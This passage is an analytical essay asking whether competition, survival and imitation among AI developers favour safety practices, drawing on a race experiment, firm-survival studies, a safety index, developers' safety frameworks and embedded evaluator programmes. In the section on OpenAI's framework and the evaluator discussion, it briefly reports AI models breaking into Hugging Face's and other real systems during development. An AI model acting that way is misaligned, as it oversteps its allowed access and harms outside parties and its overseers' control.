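There was no experiment on a race of this kind until July 2026, when *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reported one. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed it. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, they chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately. Two safe players got 1 unit each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

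The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but could then lose everything to a setback. The risk of a setback was proportional to the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

The experimenters had registered two main expectations in advance: people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their choices in a separate gambling task would predict how often they played unsafely. The data supported neither. From the second round on, people chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The difference between 10% and the higher risks was barely statistically significant, and the experimenters had added the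 10% treatment after seeing how people behaved in the other two.

At the highest risk, two players who always chose the safe move could expect 59 units each, while two who always chose the unsafe move could expect only 6.8 each.

The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. After a rival's unsafe move, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high in a simple regression, and 1.8 to 1.9 times as high once the regression allowed for interactions between past moves and race position. In a different regression, which gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only 1.3 times as high and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore reflect differences in how reckless the pairs were throughout.

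The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, and "falling behind drives unsafe development" overstates it. When both players had just played safe, falling behind was associated with more unsafe moves, but this was significant (p = 0.048) only in the version of the full regression that also controlled for a player's first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates are in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to make another.

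To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han use the same copying rule as the earlier race model, with four types of player. One is always safe, one is always unsafe, and two copy their rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. When success strongly influences copying, the model predicts almost no unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90%, but real people played unsafely more than half the time. The model fits best when β, the strength of that influence, is 0.01 and players switch strategy at random 5% of the time. With that β, a player who sees another earning 10 units more copies them with a probability of 52.5%, compared with 50% if earnings had no influence. The model then reproduces the broad pattern across the three risk levels, but largely because selection is very weak.

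The experiment also did not test selection among firms. Each participant played one race against one opponent, so nobody could compare companies across an industry and copy the most profitable one. A calculating firm in Fudenberg and Koh's race might also react to its rival's last move. The setback hit only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about harm to outsiders.

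### What is left for a second level

Defenders of levels of selection have to concede that firm selection and imitation can already explain why a practice may disappear slowly after it stops being profitable, why two industries with the same payoffs may end up with different practices, and how a safety policy can spread when hardly any developers close.

Van den Bergh and Gowdy reply that economics, by treating a firm as an individual, misses what happens inside it. Selection among employees may favor different behavior from selection among routines or firms. They suggest that which is stronger might depend on the firm's size, its market, regulation and public opinion, among other things. In their view, limiting a model to one level of selection is "unnecessarily restrictive".

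As a criticism of all economics, this goes too far. Economists have a large theory of conflicts between principals and agents, such as owners and managers, whose goals and information differ. Van den Bergh and Gowdy discuss that theory but think it neglects the specific features of groups. They also admit that their own approach has a weakness, because models of group selection mostly concern people who behave alike, whereas a firm's routines depend on people doing different jobs, such as building AI systems and testing them.

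Their criticism has more force against the models in this section, although a one-level model can account for a surprising amount. An economist could take Hopenhayn's model, replace productivity with the share of a developer's teams that test fully, and let each developer's share decline each year at whatever rate the data showed. Suppose careless teams gain on careful ones as in the earlier equation, so that a careful share *x* falls by 0.1*x*(1 − *x*) a year. A developer at 100% loses nothing, one at 50% loses 2.5 percentage points, and one at 75% loses about 1.9. The economist could put these figures into the model without mentioning teams. But only competition among the teams explains why the decline is fastest at 50%, and what would happen if the developer changed how it divided its budget among them.

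The one-level model does worse when a developer splits. In the earlier example, only careful teams left, so the new developer was much more careful than its parent. A model that assigns the new developer its parent's average carefulness would miss this difference. To predict it, the economist has to know which teams left, which effectively adds a second level to the model.

Closures can raise the same problem. A one-level model can easily remove a failed developer and raise the industry's average testing if that developer tested less than most. But the failed developer's careful teams may find new jobs. Their habits may survive if one careful rival hires them all, but will probably weaken if the teams scatter among careless developers.

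How often a second level of selection matters depends on how much developers change from within. Van den Bergh and Gowdy describe a theory by the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman in which organisations settle on a structure early and rarely alter it, so an industry changes mainly as new organisations replace old ones. A model with a single population of firms is enough if AI developers are that rigid and seldom split, or if chief executives decide every safety practice and everyone complies. A second level helps explain developers where practices spread or shrink among teams through budgets, promotions and hiring, without anyone at the top having chosen the result.

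## Does safety affect which developers survive and grow?

Competition between developers can make a safety practice more common only if developers that adopt it tend to outgrow or outlast the others. The added-dynamics view therefore needs evidence that safety affects success. Economists have long studied whether markets favour better firms, but usually by looking at productivity rather than safety.

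### Selection in ordinary industries

Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers, and one produces $100,000 of value per worker while the other produces $200,000. If the second firm grows until it employs two-thirds of the workers, the industry's average rises from $150,000 to about $167,000, although neither firm has improved. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, estimated how much of the productivity growth in real industries happens this way. They used data on 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US between 2000 and 2007, and split each change in an industry's average productivity, Π, into two parts:

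$$\Delta \Pi = \sum_i \bar s_i\,\Delta \pi_i + \sum_i \Delta s_i\,\bar \pi_i$$

Here $s_i$ is a firm's share of the workers, $\pi_i$ is its productivity, and a bar means the average of two consecutive years. The first sum measures improvement within firms, and the second measures the movement of workers between firms. The second sum is nearly the same as the between-developer term in the Price equation, but the Price term uses first-year productivity instead of the two-year average.

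In the median industry, the between-firm part made up 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the US, 6% in the UK and −1% in Germany, where workers moved slightly towards less productive firms. The figures vary a lot by industry. In computers and electronics, probably the closest of these industries to AI, the share was 51% in the UK but −3% in Germany.

Dosi and colleagues also checked whether more productive firms increased their sales faster. Productivity accounted for about a seventh to a fifth of the variation in growth, and nearly all of that came from recent changes in productivity. A firm that was consistently more productive than its rivals grew hardly any faster. If safety works the same way, a developer will gain little from a long record of careful testing.

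They suspect that this is partly because firms in the same industry often serve different buyers. A Fiat 500 does not compete with a Ferrari, so it matters little which maker is more productive. The market for AI may be divided too, and safety might help a developer that sells to hospitals more than one whose customers mostly want a chatbot for fun.

The data did not show whether a firm had closed or only had missing records, so these figures leave out closures and new firms. That is a serious gap because both are central to the added-dynamics view. Earlier studies found that closures and new firms had small effects on productivity growth in the US and Israel and larger ones in Canada. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri found that more productive new firms were more likely to survive, but that relative profitability made no significant difference. Together, productivity and relative profitability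 explained only a modest part of the variation in which firms closed.

Research on management practices may be a closer comparison than research on productivity, because a safety practice is a way of working rather than an outcome. In *What Drives Differences in Management Practices*, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) surveyed 35,000 American manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015. They found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm, leaving 60% between firms. Practices can therefore differ substantially at both levels, as multilevel selection requires. Bloom told Stanford Graduate School of Business that plants with more standardised practices grew faster and were more likely to survive.

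The link between management practices and growth is probably weak, though. Bloom and colleagues found that management practices accounted for a little over 20% of the variation in productivity. If productivity accounts for about a sixth of the variation in growth, and practices affect growth only through productivity, then practices account for only about 3% of the variation in growth. This is a rough calculation from two different sets of firms. These practices make money for the firm, so a practice that costs the developer money and mostly protects strangers should have an even weaker link to growth, or a negative one.

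### Do safer firms last longer?

The most direct test comes from workplace safety. In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. They measured safety by claims for injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days or were likely to cause permanent disability. Organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the team had expected safer organisations to last longer because they would attract and keep better staff.

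Among organisations with more than 100 employees, those with claims survived better, until claim costs passed about $9 million a quarter, which hardly any organisation would reach. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and high claim costs were more likely to harm young or fast-growing organisations. The leading AI developers are large but also young and growing quickly, so it is hard to say which results would apply to them.

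The data could not show why injuries and survival were correlated. A busy factory may have both more accidents and better prospects, although the researchers tried to rule this out by controlling for growth, output per worker, staff turnover and industry.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, could better separate cause from coincidence because California regulators had picked workplaces for inspection at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, with no discernible harm to their sales, credit ratings or ability to stay in business.

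I would give the Californian result more weight on whether safety causes firms to fail, though 409 pairs are too few to rule out a small effect on closures. Both findings could be true, since an inspector may make a firm fix cheap problems while the expensive ones remain. Neither study found that safer firms last longer. Firms also have more reason to protect their own workers, who can claim compensation or leave, than to protect strangers. An AI developer might still gain from care if it prevented a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company, but that benefit would not show up in data on ordinary injury claims.

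### The record since 2019

Few organisations have trained leading AI models, and it is unclear which organisations qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers. A panel of seven experts graded them on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling more powerful systems. Scores use the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

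| Developer | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

The developers clearly differ, so selection between them could act on those differences. But low ratings have not put any of them out of business. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, lists the six companies in that year's index: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). All six are still in the 2026 index, where Meta, the only one to fail outright in 2024, ranks fourth.

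The institute mostly chooses companies that have, or recently had, the most capable models, so a developer that gives up may never appear in the table. Germany's Aleph Alpha, for example, started in 2019 and, The Logic reported, stopped developing general-purpose models in mid-2024 to concentrate on software for building chatbots and other applications. In April 2026 it agreed to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer also founded in 2019. Aleph Alpha's shareholders were to receive about 10% of the combined company.

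Safety doesn't seem to have played much part in Aleph Alpha's merger with Cohere. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Aleph Alpha cited its customer relationships, many of them with public bodies in the European Union, as a major reason for the merger. A source told The Decoder that Aleph Alpha's contracts with Germany's digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg were a major draw for Cohere. Aleph Alpha also sold to heavily regulated industries, where customers have more reason than most to want reliable AI, but it still stopped competing to build general models.

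Some AI developers have stopped being serious competitors without going bankrupt, as Inflection AI did after Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. But such cases are few, and I know of no leading developer that closed because customers or courts punished it for poor safety, or because careful testing made it too slow.

Changes within the surviving developers are easier to find. Eight developers appear in both of the last two editions of the index. One improved its grade, four fell and three stayed the same. Any change in the simple average for these eight comes from changes in their own grades, not from developers entering or leaving. Some of the change may reflect the new edition's methods, since the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

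The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-rated developers, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary safety system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement. Selection between developers cannot explain the retreat, because all four survived and moved in the same direction. Economic race models explain it more easily because they predict that each developer's restraint will depend on what it expects its rivals to do.

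### Did safety help Anthropic grow?

Anthropic is the best case for selection in favour of safety. It has the highest rating in the index, and its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

But there are at least four problems with crediting this to safety:

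- Customers may have bought Anthropic's models because they were good at writing software. Talented researchers could produce both better models and better safety work, with neither causing the other.
- The causation may run the other way. Revenue and investment pay for safety researchers, outside testers and the long documents that earn high ratings.
- Demand for AI grew generally. The between-developer term depends on growth relative to the industry, and it is difficult to measure this when Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud belong to larger companies with other sources of income.
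- The ratings measure safety imperfectly. The institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes little would score badly.

Anthropic has also lost business because of its restraint. The institute recounts that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, a model with extra safeguards, within days of its release. Anthropic's revenue still rose over the year. But nobody can observe how fast it would have grown if it had been less careful, and one company is not enough to establish a correlation between safety and growth.

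### Few developers and a lot of luck

Suppose that four of eight developers are careful, and two of the eight close for reasons unrelated to safety. The chance that both are careless is 6 in 28, or about 21%. If both were, an observer might conclude that the market had punished carelessness. With 80 developers, half of them careful, and 20 closing at random, the chance that all 20 were careless would be about one in 26 million.

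The same problem affects growth. Let $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_p$ be the standard deviations of growth and testing among *n* developers of equal size. If growth has nothing to do with testing, luck will still produce a between-developer term whose typical size, positive or negative, is

$$\frac{\sigma_w \sigma_p}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

If the true correlation between testing and growth is 0.1, selection contributes $0.1\,\sigma_w\sigma_p$. Luck typically contributes about 3.5 times as much among nine developers, but only about a third as much among a thousand, because it mostly averages out. A weak advantage can therefore transform an industry of thousands of firms but makes little difference among nine.

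Small numbers also make it hard to find out whether there is an advantage at all. Among nine developers, the correlation between safety and growth would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The corresponding figure for productivity and growth in Dosi and colleagues' data is only about 0.4. Detecting a link of that strength would take nearly fifty developers for an 80% chance of success. The lack of evidence that safety affects growth is therefore not good evidence that it has no effect. (Small numbers of developers also make care harder to sustain in Traulsen and Nowak's model.)

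Investors can weaken selection further. In Alchian's account, a firm survives by making a positive profit, but a developer can also survive on its investors' money. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising income. A developer with such funding can survive for years whether or not its customers value its safety practices.

Governments do something similar when they want a developer of their own. Fortune (2026) described efforts to build "sovereign AI" in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and several other countries. These efforts give priority to local companies and infrastructure. The German and Canadian governments both backed Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha. If a government keeps a developer in business because the developer is French or Canadian, we can't infer anything about its testing from its survival.

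Money from investors and governments can strengthen selection for safety. An investor could refuse to fund developers that lack outside testing, and a government could award contracts only to developers that have it. Their money would then increase the between-developer term, possibly by more than customers would. It weakens selection for safety when they give it for other reasons, as when the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and Anthropic lost a contract.

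### Hanson on large cultures and small firms

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues more broadly that cultures evolve badly when there are too few competitors. Corporate cultures evolve well, he thinks, because there are many small firms, they differ, and the ones with bad cultures go bankrupt. National cultures used to evolve similarly, but hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and increasingly into one global elite culture. Cultures also rarely die now, because of peace and wealth. Their values keep changing, but hardly anything removes the harmful changes, a problem Hanson calls cultural drift.

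*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises the biological premise as evolution between species mattering more than evolution within them. Hanson's evidence, in *Cultural Network Structure*, is that more of today's species descend from fragmented habitats, such as rivers, coral reefs and rainforests, than from large connected ones. A commenter there who also defends group selection objects that counting species can mislead, because there are very many beetle species and only three elephant species, and it isn't clear what that implies about the importance of selection between groups.

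AI developers are firms, whose cultures Hanson considers healthier than national ones, but the leading developers look more like his national cultures. There are few of them, they rarely fail, and the four highest-rated have loosened their pledges together. If he is right, nothing ensures that changes in their safety culture will be improvements.

In the data on manufacturing firms, selection between firms was weak, yet productivity grew, mostly because firms improved from within. Managers can copy a better machine or fix an expensive mistake even when their firm is not at risk of failing. This suggests that a small number of long-lived organisations can do well without much selection if the people running them can see what works and benefit from doing it.

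This is a good reply when a practice benefits the developer. It is much less reassuring for tests that protect strangers from rare accidents, because a developer gains little from improving them and may not find out for years that they have got worse. Hanson's worry therefore seems to apply to the same practices that economists already expect developers to neglect.

### How Darwinian is the competition?

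Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to judge how closely a process resembles a full case of natural selection. Computer viruses spread at different rates but mostly do not mutate, and empires grow and collapse without producing distinct offspring, so both count as marginal cases.

Their subject is AI systems, but the same comparison works for developers:

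| Feature | Full case of natural selection | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Parents have distinct offspring | Developers mostly grow or shrink, and occasionally split |
| Inheritance | Traits come from one or two parents | Developers also copy their rivals |
| Source of success | The individual's own traits | Often a rich owner or a friendly government |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Executives can replace a whole safety policy at once |
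| What does the selecting | A blind process | Customers, investors and regulators with aims of their own |

Developers resemble empires more than animals on most of these features. The Price equation still applies, since it covers marginal cases too. But the resemblance makes it unwise to expect selection to refine safety practices as it refined the eye, because that took many generations and there have been hardly any generations of developers.

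Boudry and Friederich consider the last feature the most important, and compare developing AI to breeding dogs. Dogs compete to reproduce, but most breeds are gentle because people choose which ones breed. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry notes that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. By this standard, customers, investors and regulators act as breeders of AI developers, although they want different things.

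Aviation shows that such breeding can favour safety. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, and Boudry and Friederich give much of the credit to passengers' demand for safe flights. They also cite Pan Am, where the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. But they credit better engineering and regulation too, which could make every airline safer without any of them closing. Pan Am's bankruptcy is consistent with selection between firms, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from such selection.

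They concede that AI is harder to control than aircraft or nuclear reactors. A regulator can check a reactor for known faults such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI can cause harm in many unrelated ways, and its own engineers often cannot explain what it does. They conclude that AI systems will not necessarily evolve to be selfish, which could be true even if developers became less careful. Dog breeders can select for gentleness because they notice when a dog bites, but customers and regulators cannot see that a developer has quietly stopped looking for rare failures.

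## Are safety practices inherited, and what happens when developers split?

Even if careful developers outgrew the others, the industry would become safer only if they stayed careful. Selection requires heredity, which here means that a developer keeps a practice from year to year and that its offshoots or imitators adopt it. There is more evidence on heredity than on growth, because several developers have published their safety policies and publicly revised them since 2023.

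### What happened to the safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling dangerous abilities that its models may acquire. For example, it might list the safeguards the developer will need if a model can help a science graduate make a biological weapon. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed within a few months, and Google DeepMind was third, in May 2024.

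Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped to start a "race to the top" and that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own. But OpenAI traces its approach partly to an earlier proposal by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and partly to laws and technical standards. OpenAI's policy may therefore share an origin with Anthropic's in METR's proposal, rather than descend from Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) refers to a broader conversation about such frameworks.

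The practice of publishing a framework has persisted, with Anthropic having issued nine versions and Google DeepMind four, but the frameworks' requirements have changed much more.

Until 2026, Anthropic's central promise was simple. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company committed itself not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It had always warned that it might revise this if other developers did not make similar commitments, and in February 2026 it did. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

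- **Anthropic is well ahead.** It will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **All its close competitors have strong safeguards.** It will wait until its own are at least as good.

A model is "highly capable", roughly, if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If a close competitor has such a model and weak safeguards, Anthropic does not promise to wait, although it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic would lose the most from restraint in this situation. The rule for a developer well ahead also resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing rule, under which the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up.

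Anthropic explains the change to its promise as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the others would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. Selection removes a practice only after it has held somebody back, so it could not have produced a change that Anthropic made because it foresaw the disadvantage.

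Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's move from mandatory to voluntary testing for whether models could spread disinformation.

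Not every change loosened a commitment:

| Developer | Practice | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons | Active since May 2025, and promised whatever rivals do | Kept |
| Anthropic | Delaying a model until its safeguards are adequate | Promised since February 2026 only in situations that depend on rivals | Made conditional |
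| Anthropic | Securing models against sophisticated insiders | Removed from the standard for its current protections in May 2025 | Loosened |
| Anthropic | Outside review of its risk reports | Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern the company can request one | Strengthened |
| Anthropic | Sharing unredacted risk reports with staff | Since July 2026, with at least 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance | Loosened |
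| OpenAI | Safeguards for high-risk models | Since April 2025, may change if a rival releases a model without them | Made conditional |
| Google DeepMind | Security against misuse | Since April 2026, includes measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups | Strengthened |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on insiders, though they were defending against somewhat different threats. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the new version of the framework an improvement but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement.

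Cost explains much of the pattern. An economist would expect a developer to keep its cheap commitments and make the expensive ones conditional. Anthropic kept its protections against chemical and biological weapons after finding that it could run them alone and at a reasonable price. It loosened its promise about future models partly because one company might be unable to put some of the safeguards in place alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

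But OpenAI's framework also shows some inertia. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to be approaching the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI had paused two weeks of training and was holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, placed Astra at the Critical level, which required stronger safeguards. A category that OpenAI had defined in advance still affected what it did, although the break-in gave it other reasons to slow down.

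A developer can also keep its safety framework but lose the people who know how to apply it, and with them what Nelson and Winter call the routine. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can compare two versions of a document, but they cannot easily tell whether a new team would recognise an odd test result that the old one would have investigated.

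Laws now make persistence harder to interpret. California, New York and the European Union have started to require large developers to publish frameworks of this kind, so a developer that still has one in 2028 may simply be obeying the law. Commitments that no law requires will be better evidence, and OpenAI (2026) says its framework includes some.

### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic's evaluators?

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising the same, including employee-like access.

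On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The White House was already considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

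On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic cited both its own promise and the Accord. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

OpenAI's programme is narrower than its main rival's, although the practice appears to have spread from one developer to the other in about a month. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months with limited access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety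 researchers complain that the programme falls far short of what Altman promised.

Altman's promise looks like imitation. He made it 17 days before the companies signed the Accord, so the signing cannot explain it, though he may have known that an agreement was coming. The November programme looks more like a response to the Accord, because OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its Accord commitments and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's promise.

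A third possibility is that the same accidents and the same advisers led both companies to adopt resident evaluators, without either copying the other. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found that its own models had broken into real systems during testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

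Several kinds of evidence could help separate these explanations:

- **What the other signatories do.** If the Accord caused the change, Google, Meta and xAI should adopt similar programmes at about the same time, even if no rival has challenged them to.
- **Which details match.** Scholars work out which manuscripts were copied from which by looking for shared mistakes. Likewise, if OpenAI's rules contained an odd provision of Anthropic's that neither the Accord nor the evaluators had asked for, that would suggest copying. Both companies' use of METR is weaker evidence, because few organisations can do this work.
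- **What happens when the pressure ends.** If the White House loses interest and both programmes shrink, outside pressure was probably holding them up. If OpenAI's programme shrinks only after Anthropic ends its own, imitation is more likely.

In the models of imitation, a developer adopts another's practice after seeing that the other earns more. Even if OpenAI did imitate Anthropic, it could not have done so for this reason, because Altman made his promise before Anthropic's evaluators had started work, when nobody could know whether they would help or harm Anthropic. He may have wanted to avoid looking less responsible than a competitor. A payoff model could easily explain that by including customers, staff or politicians who care about reputation.

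Rivals are also limited in what they can copy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) resulted from METR's access to Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Competitors can therefore see that resident evaluators exist and roughly what they concluded, but much less of how they reached those conclusions.

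### Copying spreads a practice, then removes the differences

Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, distinguish three ways one group's norms can replace another's: the group's population may grow faster, its neighbours may copy it more, or it may win a direct conflict such as a war. Copying is therefore one way cultural group selection works, provided that groups prefer to copy norms that make a group successful.

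Anthropic's policy includes a rule for copying competitors' safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. This lets better safeguards spread between developers without any developer going out of business. But Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it matches a safeguard, so the rule applies mainly to improvements it can make without a delay.

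Copying also affects the between-developer term in the Price equation. Suppose that nine developers are the same size and that those with resident evaluators grow 10 percentage points faster. The term is then 0.1 times the variance of the practice across developers:

| Developers with resident evaluators | Variance | Between-developer term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| 4 of 9 | 0.247 | 0.025 |
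| 8 of 9 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| 9 of 9 | 0 | 0 |

Copying initially helps selection, because developers vary little when only one in nine has a practice. Once about half of them have it, further copying reduces the variation, and when all nine have it, no variation remains. The evaluators may still be useful, but having them can no longer make one developer grow faster than another.

Partial copying is worse for selection because it reduces the variation that selection acts on. Suppose developers test different shares of their models, and each year every developer moves a fifth of the way towards the industry average. After five years, the average share tested is unchanged, but only about 11% of the original variance remains.

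A practice that everyone has copied may also be easy to lose, because developers can copy a rival's reasons for relaxing a rule as readily as the rule itself. After Anthropic's February 2026 revision, GovAI worried that others would use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments, though it also thought it was better to admit constraints than to retain promises that a company would not follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was harsher and treated the revision as an abandonment of earlier promises. If one developer had kept an unconditional promise, it could have served as a model for the others later and shown whether keeping such a promise makes a developer fall behind its rivals.

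It is hard to tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic copied the other in making its promises conditional on what rivals do. OpenAI adopted its clause about rivals before Anthropic's revision, but Anthropic had already reserved the right, in earlier policies, to weaken its commitments if others did not make similar ones. The two companies also faced the same competitors, so they could have reached the same position independently.

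### Centuries or months

Copying matters because extinction and splitting are slow. The New Guinea estimate of 500 to 1,000 years comes from a 1995 study by the anthropologist Joseph Soltis, with Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. In the records they used, about 2% to 31% of the groups died out each generation.

A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose that 1% of groups have a custom, that a fifth of the groups without it die out every 25 years, and that surviving groups of both kinds split at the same rate to replace them. If no group with the custom ever dies out, the ratio of groups with it to groups without it rises by 25% each generation. The custom reaches 90% of groups after about 30 generations, or 760 years.

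Events happen faster among AI developers than among clans, but the same process would still be slow. If one of nine developers starts with a practice, and a fifth of those without it close every two years, the practice takes about 38 years to reach 90% of developers. This assumes that developers close much more often than they have so far, and that those with the practice never fail. With only nine developers, chance would also matter more than this calculation allows.

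In Boyd and Richerson's 2002 model, a norm can spread between groups without any group dying out. People sometimes copy successful neighbours in other groups, and once enough members of a group have adopted the neighbours' norm, the whole group shifts to it. The norm spreads at a pace set by how quickly people copy one another. Safety frameworks spread at roughly that pace, reaching three leading developers in eight months without any of them closing. If METR's proposal inspired all three, the frameworks spread from a common source, but still far too fast for extinction and splitting to explain.

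### What offshoots take with them

Employees who leave a company to found their own may take the old company's habits with them. The sociologist Damon Phillips tested this in a 2005 article, using records from 1946 to 1996 to trace the founders of Silicon Valley law firms back to the firms they had left. He found that founders were more likely to promote women in their new firms if women had held leading positions at their old ones, and less likely to if their old firms had kept women in junior positions.

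Law firms are a useful comparison because partners take colleagues, clients and ways of working with them, much as a group of AI researchers might. Phillips also found in 2002 that when people moved from an old firm to a new one, the new firm was more likely to survive and the old firm less likely. Part of this association could arise because lawyers leave firms that are already in trouble. Still, it suggests that anyone who studies an offshoot should study the parent too.

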